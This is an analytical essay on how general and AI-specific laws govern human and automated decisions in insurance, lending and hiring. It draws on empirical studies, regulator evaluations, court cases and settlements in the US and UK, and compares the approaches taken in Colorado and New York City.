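American health insurance has a rule about the content of the decision. Medicare is the federal health programme for older and some disabled people, and private insurers run versions of it called Medicare Advantage plans. The government pays these insurers a set amount per member, so they keep more money if they approve less care.

Under a 2023 federal rule that has applied since January 2024, the insurers must decide whether care is medically necessary based on each patient's circumstances, including medical history, doctors' recommendations and clinical notes. A doctor or other suitable professional must review a refusal on medical grounds before the insurer issues it. The rule applies whether or not the insurer uses AI, so an insurer would also break it by ending every patient's stay after 17 days because a printed table gave that as the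 average.

In February 2024, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) explained that under the rule, an insurer may use an algorithm to help estimate how long a patient will need care but cannot end coverage based on that estimate alone. The insurer has to look at the patient's current condition. CMS proposed additional rules on AI later that year but did not adopt them in its April 2025 final rule, so the general rule continued to govern insurers' use of algorithms.

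The best-known dispute concerns nH Predict, a tool from a UnitedHealth subsidiary that estimates how long patients will need care after leaving hospital. It compares each patient with records of past ones. In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota, alleging that it used the tool's estimates in place of doctors' judgment and pressured staff to keep patients' stays close to those estimates. UnitedHealth says the tool only helps plan care and that doctors make coverage decisions under Medicare's criteria.

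The families also allege that only about 0.2 per cent of members appeal refusals, and that more than 90 per cent of the appealed refusals were overturned. If both figures are right, then of 10,000 refused patients, 20 appealed and at least 18 won. That would be alarming for those 20, but they probably had stronger cases than the rest, so the reversal rate is weak evidence about the other 9,980. It also does not distinguish the tool's errors from the reviewers'.

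In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them. He let the families pursue claims that UnitedHealth had broken its contract and its duty of good faith. The plan documents had told members that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, and checking whether they had done so would not require the court to rewrite Medicare's standards. Tunheim also excused the families from completing the official appeals process first. His ruling did not decide whether nH Predict had determined anyone's care, and the case moved on to evidence gathering.

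### When it still matters who decided

The Medicare rule makes a refusal unlawful if it ignores the patient's circumstances, whether a doctor or a model produced it. The surviving contract claim instead depends on who made the decision. UnitedHealth had promised its members a human decision, so a refusal made by software could breach the contract even if it was medically sound. An activity-level duty makes the decision-maker's identity largely irrelevant to a firm's liability, but the firm's own promises can make it relevant again.

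Where a claimant must look for proof also depends on whether a person or the vendor's model made the decision. If the delivery driver's insurer says that its underwriter refused her on the underwriter's own judgment, the driver needs the underwriter's notes and record with similar applicants. If the vendor's score decided the matter, the driver needs the model and other people's scores, which may belong to a company she has not sued. Most customers cannot tell in advance which they will need, so the insurer should record what the model recommended, what the underwriter saw and whether the underwriter changed anything.

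Remedies differ most. If one underwriter is biased, the insurer can review her past decisions and retrain or replace her. If the fault is in a vendor's model, an order against one insurer does not stop the vendor's other customers from using it. Mobley is seeking an order against Workday itself. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, so a single change to it could affect far more applicants than a judgment against any one employer. But Workday cannot give Mobley a job at Hewlett Packard, and a model vendor cannot issue the delivery driver a policy, so for those remedies each would need an order against the firm that rejected them.

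## Do these duties change how customers are treated?

Two kinds of research bear on whether these duties work. Some studies compare how staff and software treat minority customers under the same law. Others measure how prices and refusals change when lawmakers impose a new rule or a regulator enforces an existing one. A finding of one kind is weak evidence about the other. For example, software might discriminate less than loan officers under a law that barely restrains either, and a ban might change every price in a market regardless of how firms set them.

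### Lending by people and by software

American mortgages suit this kind of comparison because many lenders do not bear the risk that the borrower will default. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies, buy the loans and take on that risk. In return they charge a fee that depends mainly on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the home. If two borrowers match on both, the lender pays the same fee for their credit risk, so a gap between their interest rates must have another cause.

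Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, found that Black and Latino borrowers paid significantly more than others with equivalent risk, particularly in neighbourhoods with many minority residents, at a total cost of over $450 million a year. Fintech lenders, which process applications online and largely by algorithm, had gaps similar to other lenders' on loans of this type. Their gaps were smaller on some loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, a government agency: those made between 2009 and 2015, and refinancing loans made in 2018 and 2019. Removing the loan officer therefore reduced the disparity in only some parts of the market.

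An earlier version of the research, Bartlett and colleagues' 2019 working paper, had findings more favorable to software. It estimated that lenders had rejected 740,000 to 1.3 million minority applications because of discrimination from 2009 to 2015, but that fintech lenders did not discriminate in approvals. It put the price gap on home-purchase loans at 0.079 percentage points, or about $240 in the first year of a $300,000 mortgage.

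Mortgage borrowers can pay "points", an upfront charge that buys a lower interest rate. In a 2021 study, the economists Neil Bhutta and Aurel Hizmo found that minority borrowers paid higher rates on FHA loans but less in points, and that the two differences offset each other. Lenders had offered both groups the same combinations of rates and points. Some of what looks like discrimination in rates may therefore reflect which borrowers have cash to spare at the time of purchase.

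Refusals allow a more direct comparison of people and software, because many lenders run an application through an automated underwriting system that is not given the applicant's race, and then make their own decision. In 2018 and 2019, lenders refused about 18 per cent of Black applicants, more than twice the rate for white applicants. According to *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, risk factors that the researchers could observe explain most of the racial gaps in refusals, leaving 1 to 2 percentage points. The automated recommendations indicate that risk factors missing from the data explain at least some of the remainder.

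Loan officers seem to have added little disparate treatment in those years. But the automated systems were less likely to approve minority applicants, who had lower credit scores on average and borrowed more heavily. When officers and software agree, both may be applying a standard with a disparate impact, and comparing their decisions cannot show whether that standard is justified.

The best evidence in favour of automation comes from the US government's Paycheck Protection Program, which provided about $800 billion in loans to small businesses during the Covid-19 pandemic. Private lenders chose which firms to serve, but the government guaranteed the loans, so credit risk hardly mattered. *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024) found that Black-owned firms got these loans mainly from automated fintech lenders, especially in areas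 with more racial hostility. An earlier version, *Racial Disparities in Access to Small Business Credit*, found that Black-owned firms were 12.1 percentage points more likely than other firms to have borrowed from a fintech lender, after allowing for postcode, industry, loan size and approval date.

This could reflect where business owners chose to apply. It is more telling that traditional banks lent more to Black-owned firms after automating their own processing. Howell and colleagues think automation removed some human bias, but they also think it made small loans worthwhile and let banks serve places far from their branches. The programme is limited evidence about ordinary lending because the government guaranteed the loans, so the software did not have to predict repayment. Models can learn biased patterns from past decisions when they make that prediction. Other economists found signs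 of fraud concentrated among certain fintech lenders, so some of the speed came from less checking.

*Predictably Unequal?*, a 2022 paper by Andreas Fuster and three co-authors, compares a traditional statistical model with machine learning for predicting defaults on US mortgages. Machine learning was more accurate overall, but Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to benefit from it. In a simulated market, it widened the gaps in interest rates both between racial groups and within them. The paper attributes most of this widening to machine learning's ability to find complicated relationships between permitted factors and default, and only a little to its ability to infer borrowers' race. That is awkward for the legal distinction between proxies and real risk factors, because removing every proxy would have left most of the widening in place. However, no lender had charged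 these simulated rates.

All these studies predate firms' use of language models, and early audits of those models have produced conflicting results. In 2024 Donald Bowen and colleagues at Lehigh University gave several models real mortgage applications, varying the race and credit score attached to each. The models recommended refusing Black applicants more often, and Black applicants needed scores about 120 points higher than white applicants to be approved at the same rate. A short instruction to avoid bias almost removed the difference. In 2023 researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested its model Claude 2 on 70 kinds of decision, including loans and insurance claims. The model tended to favour women and non-white people and to disfavour people over 60. Telling it that discrimination was illegal sharply reduced these differences.

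Developers have replaced those models several times over, but newer models are probably still sensitive to wording. If one sentence in the instructions can remove a gap, another may bring it back, so a lender would have to test its own set-up every time it changed the prompt or the model. It can't determine whether it is complying with the law from research on language models in general.

### Motor premiums after the ban on pricing by sex

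Figures from the UK comparison site Confused.com suggest that the ban that followed *Test-Achats* failed to close the gap between men's and women's motor insurance quotes. The average man's quote was £27 higher than the average woman's when the ban took effect at the end of 2012, and £101 higher four years later.

These averages come from different people with different cars, so they cannot show what the ban did. Insurers also knew the ban's date in advance and may have adjusted their prices before it. And in April 2013 the UK changed the law on personal injury claims to cut legal costs and fraud, which affected what insurers expected to pay.

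An invented example shows what a better study has to measure. Suppose a woman with a small engine has an expected cost of £300. A large engine adds £200 and being a man adds £100, so a man with a large engine has an expected cost of £600. Half the customers are women. Of the women, 80 per cent have small engines, and 80 per cent of the men have large ones.

| | Average woman pays | Average man pays | Gap |
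|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer prices by sex and engine | £340 | £560 | £220 |
| Insurer drops sex and recalculates | £372 | £528 | £156 |
| Insurer also keeps engine size from standing in for sex | £390 | £510 | £120 |

When the insurer drops sex from its formula and recalculates, the surcharge for a large engine rises from £200 to £260. The extra £60 arises because large-engine drivers are mostly men, so engine size now partly stands in for sex. The gap between men's and women's premiums is then £156. Without this effect it would be £120, all of it due to men's choice of car. The ban therefore reduces the gap in this example, but by less than it could. A regulator who saw only the £156 could not tell how much of it came from engine size standing in for sex.

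Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler (2014), in *How do unisex rating regulations affect gender differences in insurance premiums?*, used a motor insurer's data to compare two ways of removing sex from prices. The first simply left sex out, which was the industry's usual approach, while the second also prevented other factors from standing in for it. The resulting prices differed mainly for young and old drivers, for whom the permitted factors partly stood in for sex. The study covers one insurer and compares formulas, so it does not show what drivers paid after the ban.

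In Britain, occupation is the factor most suspected of standing in for a driver's sex. Stephen McDonald, an economist at Newcastle University, compared online quotes from before and after the ban and found that young drivers' prices rose in jobs done mostly by men relative to jobs done mostly by women. Actuarial Post's *Occupation not a proxy for gender in UK motor insurance* reports that Fitch Ratings, a credit-rating agency, disagreed. Fitch argued that a driver's job reveals driving habits and lifestyle, and cited a survey suggesting that insurers had not used occupation as a proxy. But the survey dated from 2011, when insurers could still ask a driver's sex and didn't need a proxy, so it can't show whether they used one after the ban.

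Men still pay more on comparison sites. In *Mr, Mrs, Miss or Ms*, by the consumer organisation Which?, the head of one site, Quotezone, says customers with the title "Mr" often get higher quotes. He attributes this to average differences in occupation, mileage, claims and convictions, not to the title itself. He may well be right about convictions, which are evidence of how someone drives. Occupation is harder to judge, because it can indicate mileage for one job and sex for another.

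The ban had clearer effects on private health insurance in Germany. Women there had paid more than men, and after the ban they became more likely, relative to men, to switch from public to private insurance. Customers respond when a ban changes the price they are offered, including customers who cost the insurer more than they pay.

### The UK ban on charging loyal customers more

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has evaluated its 2022 ban on quoting renewing customers more than new ones, using much better data than exist for the European ruling. Before the ban, it found that most home and motor insurers used complex and opaque methods to identify the customers least likely to switch, then raised those customers' prices year after year.

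Chan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies*, collected policies from 16 home insurers and 13 motor insurers, covering the period from 2019 to early 2024. The sample was about a tenth of each firm's customers. Average prices moved as follows:

| | 2019–2021 | 2022 to early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Home, new customers | £177 | £222 |
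| Home, existing customers | £272 | £272 |
| Motor, new customers | £458 | £569 |
| Motor, existing customers | £437 | £460 |

In home insurance, the extra amount that existing customers paid almost halved, from £95 to £49. In motor insurance, the gap grew from £21 to £109, with new customers paying more. The FCA counts this as a success too, because long-standing motor customers are much less risky on average. If a new customer is likely to cost the insurer £400 and a loyal one £300, and both are charged £450, the insurer makes £50 on the first and £150 on the second. To stop overcharging loyal customers, it has to charge them less than new ones.

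Neither comparison shows that the ban caused the changes, since inflation pushed up repair costs over the same period. There was also no obvious control group, because the ban applied to every insurer at once. Chan and colleagues compared lines of business in which insurers had charged customers much more the longer they stayed and lines in which they had charged only slightly more. If the ban worked, prices should have fallen more in the first group. They estimate that the ban cut motor premiums by £6.63 per policy, with a plausible range from £0.68 to £12.59. Across about 28 million policies, that comes to roughly £185 million a year. They expect savings of about £1.6 billion over ten years, compared with the FCA's forecast of £2.5 billion for motor insurance.

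The estimate could be too high or too low because the method uses the lines with little loyalty pricing to show what would have happened without the ban, and those lines compete for the same customers as the others. If rivals' cheap introductory offers disappeared, insurers that had never overcharged loyal customers could raise their prices a little too.

The effect on average home insurance prices was not statistically significant. Higher prices for new customers may have offset lower prices for loyal ones, or the effect may have been too small to detect.

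Insurers could also comply with the wording of the ban while keeping some of the old profits. Chan and colleagues describe two ways. In "brand cycling", a firm launches a brand with low prices, raises them for everyone once it has enough customers, and starts again with another brand. In "tiered pricing", it sells new customers a cheap basic version while existing ones stay on a version renamed Silver or Gold. The comparison site Go.Compare found that the number of basic "essentials" motor policies almost tripled after the ban. Insurers may have been avoiding the ban, but household budgets were also tight in those years and many people wanted cheaper cover. The FCA judges such cases one by one.

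The ban stops insurers from pricing by how long a customer has stayed, but by design it does not fully stop them from profiting from predictions about who will stay. Insurers still make somewhat higher profits on long-standing customers, and the FCA generally accepted their explanations. One explanation was that people who do not choose a policy on price when they first buy it are also less likely to leave. An insurer may earn more from such customers as long as it charges new customers of the same type the same amount.

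Even so, this rule changed what firms do. Each renewal quote can be compared with a definite figure, whereas a rule against unfair discrimination gives a supervisor no such figure. A senior manager must also confirm every year that the firm complies. Most of the breaches the FCA found were technical errors, such as a system failing to update the price when a customer's details changed, and firms compensated the people affected.

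The evaluation cannot show who gained, because the FCA's data describe policies and contain little about the people who hold them. The loyal customers who now pay less may be vulnerable people who found it hard to shop around, or wealthy people who chose not to. Some of those who lost the cheap introductory deals may have been poor. It is therefore unknown whether the ban narrowed any gap between protected groups, such as older and younger customers.

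### Higher premiums in areas with more ethnic minority residents

In 2022 the charity Citizens Advice reported an "ethnicity penalty" in British motor insurance. Among 18,000 people who came to it for help with debt in 2021 and reported their insurance costs, people of colour paid £250 a year more on average. The charity also commissioned 649 test quotes for six invented customers in eight postcodes, keeping most details the same. Quotes were at least £280 higher in postcodes where people of colour were the majority. White residents of those postcodes would pay the higher price too, but the charity calculated that people of colour were 13 times as likely to live in areas like these.

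Neither kind of evidence included insurers' claims costs. People seeking debt advice are also not typical drivers. Around half of the charity's debt clients cannot cover their essential costs, according to its later report, *Popping the Bonnet*. With only eight postcodes, one unusual area could affect the result a good deal. Citizens Advice checked crime, deprivation, road accidents and population density, and found they could not account for the difference.

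Barrow Cadbury Trust's *Driving Change* (2025) also used test quotes and reached a similar conclusion about poverty. The University of Bristol obtained more than 1,000 quotes for one imaginary 40-year-old woman with a five-year-old hatchback, changing only where she lived. Quotes for more deprived areas were 15 to 20 per cent higher, a difference the researchers could not directly link to the risk factors they tested.

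The FCA, which can require insurers to hand over data, replied in December 2025 with *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*, by Barakov, Barrett and colleagues. The paper analysed 6.1 million policies from insurers with 57 per cent of the market. It matched each policy to census figures for its neighbourhood, an area of 1,000 to 3,000 residents, and to the insurer's estimate of its claims costs.

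Like Citizens Advice, they found large differences before making any adjustment. In Luton, where 43 per cent of residents are from ethnic minorities, the average premium was £627, almost £300 of which was associated with the area's ethnic make-up. That amount fell to £28 after they allowed for expected claims, the driver's age, urban location, the type of policy and some other factors. The adjusted amount was £14 in Bristol and £4 in Ipswich. All these amounts come from a single statistical model applied to each place, so they do not independently confirm one another.

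The disagreement with the outside researchers is about the insurers' cost estimates. Citizens Advice and the Bristol team could check only public data on crime and collisions. Insurers know more about risk, which could be why their estimates explain so much. But if an insurer's model overestimates the cost of covering minority areas, adjusting for its estimates makes an unfair price look fair. The same problem arose with the home insurer whose underwriter put group B's applicants in the high-risk class on a hunch.

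To test this, Barakov and colleagues compared expected claims with actual ones. Insurers overestimated claims everywhere, by a roughly constant amount in pounds, except in the tenth of neighbourhoods with the most minority residents, where the excess was slightly larger. As a share of expected costs, the excess shrank as the minority population grew. This is fairly good evidence that insurers did not systematically overestimate claims more in neighbourhoods with more minority residents. But it is not conclusive, because 53 per cent of the figures for actual claims were missing or zero, and the researchers could not always tell a missing figure from a policy with no claim.

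Accurate estimates also do not rule out proxy discrimination. The clothes-shop loyalty card predicted claims accurately, but only because it revealed the customer's sex. City, University of London's *Insurers and regulators must stamp out discrimination in insurance pricing* (2023) reports an analysis of a motor portfolio that found proxy discrimination by ethnicity. Under standard pricing models, young members of one minority group would have paid more than if ethnicity had no direct or indirect influence on prices. The FCA's study could not have detected this, because it had data on the ethnic make-up of neighbourhoods but not on the ethnicity of individual drivers.

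In its study, the FCA examined whether prices follow expected claims, which is in effect the American cost standard. A claim of indirect discrimination under British law would also raise the question of whether insurers could use a method less harmful to ethnic minorities. The published research does not test alternatives to postcode pricing. The FCA had earlier asked major insurers how they satisfied themselves that their prices were lawful. They replied that they neither collected nor used ethnicity data, and described other steps they took. The FCA saw no sign of illegal discrimination in their replies.

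In *Motor insurance pricing and local area ethnicity*, Graeme Reynolds, the FCA's interim director of insurance, wrote that the regulator "probably can't" know what causes the remaining difference. He suggested several possible causes, including motoring convictions that the cost estimates leave out and higher prices where insurers are less sure of the risk. He concluded that the way to reduce premiums in these areas was to reduce the cost of claims.

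In a July 2026 letter to a parliamentary committee, Citizens Advice acknowledged that risk explained most of the differences but regretted that "no action followed" to help people who face high costs (Beyond the Vote, *Correspondence from Citizens Advice on consumer finance follow-up*, 2026). It had proposed vouchers for low-income drivers, but the government's motor insurance taskforce did not take up the idea. Vouchers would treat high premiums as an affordability problem, and drivers would not have to prove discrimination to get one.

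### What enforcement has changed

Massachusetts applied an existing duty to both staff and software in one investigation of Earnest, a student-loan company. Earnest agreed to pay the state $2.5 million in a July 2025 settlement. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance* sets out the allegations. Earnest denied breaking the law, and no court ruled on the allegations.

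Until 2018, Earnest's underwriters could in practice override its scoring model. For example, they might give better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm, whatever the score. The company gave them five pages of factors to consider but no policy on how to weigh them, and some applicants in similar financial circumstances got different results. Internal messages included discussions of underwriters' own biases. The attorney general alleged that Earnest designed a later model partly or wholly to reproduce such decisions. If so, Earnest built the underwriters' inconsistencies into software that it used on every applicant.

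Other allegations concerned the model's inputs and rules. Until September 2017 it scored refinancing applicants partly on the default rate among former students of their college, which penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Until June 2023 an automatic rule rejected anyone without at least a green card, the US permanent residence permit, before any assessment of their ability to repay.

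Earnest's refusal letters sometimes gave the wrong reason because employees picked reasons from a drop-down menu that lacked several factors the model used, such as the ranking of the applicant's college. Earnest then introduced a second model to generate reasons, but it sometimes produced nothing specific. When that happened, an employee had to work out why the first model had refused the applicant without being able to see how it reached its decisions.

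Under the settlement, Earnest must test its models and automatic rules for unfair disparities every year, review its underwriters' decisions every year, and keep records of both for four years. It must also use interpretable models, stop using the two college variables, and have methods for checking every reason in every refusal letter. *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), the state's press release, notes that the attorney general had advised firms in April 2024 that existing consumer and anti-discrimination laws cover AI.

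These are real changes, but only to the company's procedures. The settlement does not give the size of the racial disparities or the number of people Earnest wrongly refused, so outsiders have no baseline for measuring improvement. Earnest had stopped using default rates in its refinancing model almost eight years before the settlement, so the settlement did not cause that change. The company must report to the attorney general each year, and those reports, if published, could show whether approvals changed.

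Enforcement is quicker when the discrimination is crude. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a case brought by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal employment discrimination law. The agency alleged that the company's software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, more than 200 people in total. One rejected applicant applied again with a later date of birth and was offered an interview, which gave her evidence of discrimination without statistics or access to the code. Her test would not have exposed a model that gave older applicants slightly lower scores, because changing the date of birth on one application would seldom change the result.

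### Whether having to give reasons reduces discrimination

None of these studies isolates the effect of a duty to give reasons. The renewal ban and the unisex rule restricted what insurers could charge, and the lending studies compare decision-makers who all had the same duty to explain refusals. Earnest's letters show that a firm can give inaccurate reasons for years, but not whether accurate ones would have changed any decision.

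The most important American duty, which requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, is also the hardest to evaluate. The 1976 amendments that introduced it also extended the ban on credit discrimination, which had covered sex and marital status, to race and other grounds. If lenders treated Black applicants better afterwards, it would be hard to tell which change was responsible. Both changes also applied nationwide, so researchers can't compare states with and without the new rules.

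Insurance offers better opportunities to study the effects of these duties because states act at different times. Oregon's rule on explaining premium increases and Washington's stronger version start almost a year apart. Economists could compare insurers' prices there with prices in neighbouring states before and after each rule begins. They would still need to know or estimate customers' ethnicity. They would also learn nothing about refusals, since both rules apply only to people who already have a policy.

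Psychologists have studied the related question of whether people judge better when they expect to have to justify themselves. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed this laboratory research in 1999 and concluded that people think more carefully if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain it to a well-informed audience whose views they do not know. People tend to say what the audience wants to hear if they already know what that is, and to defend their decision if they have already made it.

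An underwriter knows before she opens a file that she may have to give reasons, so the first condition is met. But refused customers rarely know much about underwriting, and the underwriter usually knows which reasons her employer accepts. At Earnest, those reasons were listed in a menu.

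## What do laws written specifically for AI or automation add?

Massachusetts could apply the same duties to decisions by Earnest's underwriters and its models because those duties came from general consumer and anti-discrimination law. Other lawmakers have written duties that apply only when software makes or influences a decision. Lawyers were already arguing about such rules when contracts, signatures and payments moved online, long before machine learning became common.

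### The case for leaving the tool out of the law

In *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?* (2006), the Dutch legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops pointed out that people want several different things from technology-neutral law. Some want it to regulate the effects of conduct and ignore the means. Others want it not to favour one technology over a competitor, or not to need rewriting every few years. These aims can conflict with legal certainty, because a rule abstract enough to last for decades may leave firms unsure what it requires today.

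Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that favours light regulation of technology, argued in *Ten Principles for Regulation That Does Not Harm AI Innovation* (2023) that the same acts should be legal or illegal for an AI system as for a person. He also warned lawmakers against fixing only the part of a problem that involves AI. If an underwriter refuses the delivery driver on a hunch, a law that covers only models does not help her, though she needs an explanation just as much as someone refused by a model.

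The Geneva Association, a research body whose members run insurance companies, took a similar position in *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Insurance* (2023). It argued that existing insurance rules already deal with many of the risks, and that AI laws covering every sector may fit insurance badly. Its members would bear the cost of new rules, which gives it a reason to prefer the existing ones, but insurance law does already cover prices and refusals that come from a model.

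Neutral rules also give firms no reason to relabel their tools. An insurer could reduce its model to a printed points table, have a clerk add up the totals, and refuse nearly the same applicants as before. A neutral duty would still apply to those refusals, even if a law about AI might not.

Neutral rules have also been more durable. Lenders still explain refusals under a duty that Congress created in 1976. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, barely covered general-purpose models, and lawmakers had to add rules for them after ChatGPT appeared. Colorado repealed its AI Act before it took effect, though more because of political opposition than any change in the technology.

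### What neutral rules can miss

One argument for special rules is that a shared system can repeat the same mistake across many companies. Suppose five motor insurers each wrongly refuse one good driver in ten. If their mistakes are independent, one good driver in 100,000 will be refused by all five, but if they all buy the same model, one in ten will be. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman argue that arbitrary decisions become a serious wrong when the same system shuts a person out across a whole sector. Under general law, each insurer's refusal is judged separately, and a court may find nothing wrong with any of them.

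However, a shared printed table would have the same effect, and American lenders relied on a few credit scores long before they used machine learning. The argument from scale is therefore about how many firms use the same tool, and a rule based on it could apply to any widely shared scoring system, whether or not it is AI.

Opacity is a weaker reason to write separate laws for models, since people also explain their own judgments poorly. But a firm can record a model's versions, inputs and test results before anyone complains, which it cannot do for a person's intuition. These records help the firm in court, but general law seldom requires them.

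Some neutral rules also assume that a person makes the decision. In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), the Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses described four problems that new technology causes for law. The technology may create conduct that needs a special rule, make it unclear how existing rules apply, leave rules covering too much or too little, or make them obsolete. US law on disparate treatment usually requires intent, which software doesn't have, so it is unclear how the law applies to software's decisions, and it may cover too little.

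Disparate impact does not require intent, but Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst argued in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016) that it also leaves a gap, because an employer can often justify a model by showing that it predicts what it was built to predict. Such models predict well, so the defence is easiest for the firms whose models are most likely to pick up old patterns of discrimination. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, calls for changes to existing doctrine.

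Those changes need not mention AI. European law on direct discrimination already does not require proof of intent, whether a person or a machine made the decision. Bennett Moses argued in a 2013 article that technology is seldom a good target for regulation, and that lawmakers should find and fix the gaps in the law that a new technology exposes.

Civil-rights groups want more than fixes to existing doctrine, because general law relies on victims to bring claims, and victims often do not know they have been discriminated against. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law backed a 2024 bill in Congress, the AI Civil Rights Act, that would have required independent evaluations of systems before and after firms deployed them. The bill would have made firms responsible for detecting discrimination. An applicant who has seen only her own refusal cannot detect it, and even determined claimants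 can spend years trying to find out which tools a company has, as *Huskey* shows.

Chris Reed's *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality* (2007) distinguishes rules that are indifferent to technology from rules that are only potentially neutral. An indifferent rule applies in the same way to every technology, while a potentially neutral rule is one that some technologies cannot yet comply with, though their makers could adapt them. The duty to give accurate reasons for refusing credit is indifferent in its wording, but in practice it is potentially neutral for lenders with complex models, who can comply only if they build or buy a way of finding the reasons.

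### Colorado's two laws

Colorado has tried two versions of an AI-specific law. Its 2024 AI Act was the first comprehensive state AI law to impose a duty of reasonable care on those who build and use "high-risk" systems, according to Byte Back (2026), a law-firm blog. A system was high-risk if it made, or was a substantial factor in making, an important decision about matters such as jobs, loans, housing or insurance. The duty covered known or foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination", which included both unlawful differential treatment and unlawful differential impact.

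Under a ban on discrimination, somebody has to show that a firm treated people unlawfully. A firm could have breached Colorado's duty of care, by contrast, just by failing to check a risky model, even if nobody had yet proved any harm. A firm that followed the Act's procedures, including a risk-management programme and yearly impact assessments, could have benefited from a presumption that it had taken reasonable care. Firms would also have had to give a refused person the principal reasons and, where technically feasible, an appeal to a human reviewer.

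Colorado's legislature first postponed the Act from February to June 2026 and then replaced it. Governor Jared Polis signed the new law, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. It omits the Act's duty of care, risk programmes and impact assessments, according to the law firm Davis Polk, and focuses on telling people about automated decisions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the new law covers decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit against the state delays it.

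The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, gives people rights at three points. A firm must tell people before it uses automated decision-making technology (ADMT) to influence an important decision about them, though a prominent public notice is enough. Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, it must describe in plain language the decision and the technology's part in it, and explain how to get more information. The person can then ask how to correct inaccurate data, and can have a human reconsider the decision "to the extent commercially reasonable". The right of correction does not cover opinions, predictions or scores. A borrower who was refused a loan could correct a wrong income figure but not the score a model calculated from it, though a reviewer could take the correction into account.

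The statute's list of required disclosures omits the principal reasons for the decision. The attorney general's office put them back in its first draft of the detailed rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026). Under that August draft, a firm would be in breach if it could not accurately explain the principal reasons for a model's influence on the decision. The CFPB took the same view of credit refusals in the circular it withdrew in 2025.

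The draft went further than American credit law in one respect. A firm that relied on an inference or a risk score would have to disclose it and name the personal data behind it. A landlord who demanded a double deposit might have to tell the tenant that she scored 82 out of 100 for likely property damage, based on her rental history and credit score. The draft was undemanding in other respects. It accepted "health condition information" as a specific enough reason, so someone with three medical conditions would not know which one had counted against them.

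The 2026 law also regulates the relationship between firms and their vendors, which general duties mostly leave to contract. A developer that sells a system for important decisions must tell its customers about the system's intended uses, known limits and training data. It must also give them the information they need for their own disclosures, or tell them that it is withholding something. This would help a small lender that cannot negotiate such terms. In a discrimination case, a court must divide fault between the vendor and the firm that used the system, and a contract cannot make one of them pay for the other's discrimination.

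Colorado, like Connecticut, does not accept the use of software as an excuse. Using ADMT is no defence to liability under any other state or federal law, and neither is complying with the Act, so a lender could send every required notice correctly and still lose a discrimination case.

Enforcement may be the Act's weakest part. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and until 2030 must usually give a firm 60 days to fix a violation before acting. The legislature provided $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need two-fifths of an extra employee's time. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) is only partly right to describe the revision as a shift of focus from the technology to its real-world outcomes. The new law no longer requires the system to be AI, but it places no duties on a loan officer who refuses an applicant without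 using one. The state has also dropped the one duty directly about discriminatory outcomes.

### New York City and the problem of definitions

A law triggered by automation needs a test for how much the machine contributed to a decision. In New York City, firms apply that test themselves. The city's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, covers software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias within the year before using it, and must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The audit compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. It does not have to cover age or disability, and the law does not require the employer to stop using a tool that does badly in the audit.

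The law applies only if a tool "substantially assists or replaces" an employer's discretion. The city's rules define this narrowly, covering only employers that rely on the score alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives 40 per cent of the weight to a score, 40 per cent to an interview and 20 per cent to a CV need not commission an audit, because the score, though influential, does not outweigh the interview.

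For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13, fewer than 5 per cent in each case. This doesn't prove that the rest broke the law. Some had no such tool, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. The researchers called the result "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell these employers from those that ignored the law.

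The city's enforcement did little to resolve the question. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city agency had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The agency had received only two complaints in two years, but candidates are unlikely to complain about a tool if nobody has told them it is being used.

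Colorado's attorney general seems to have learned from this. The rules the office adopted on 19 November 2026 presume that a score influenced a decision if the employer looked at it before or while deciding, according to Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a recruiting newsletter. The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the person deciding had enough time, authority and expertise, and independently reviewed substantial other information. Past decisions that went against the software also help. The employer with the 40 per cent score, which could quietly conclude that New York's law did not apply, would need records to support the same conclusion in Colorado.

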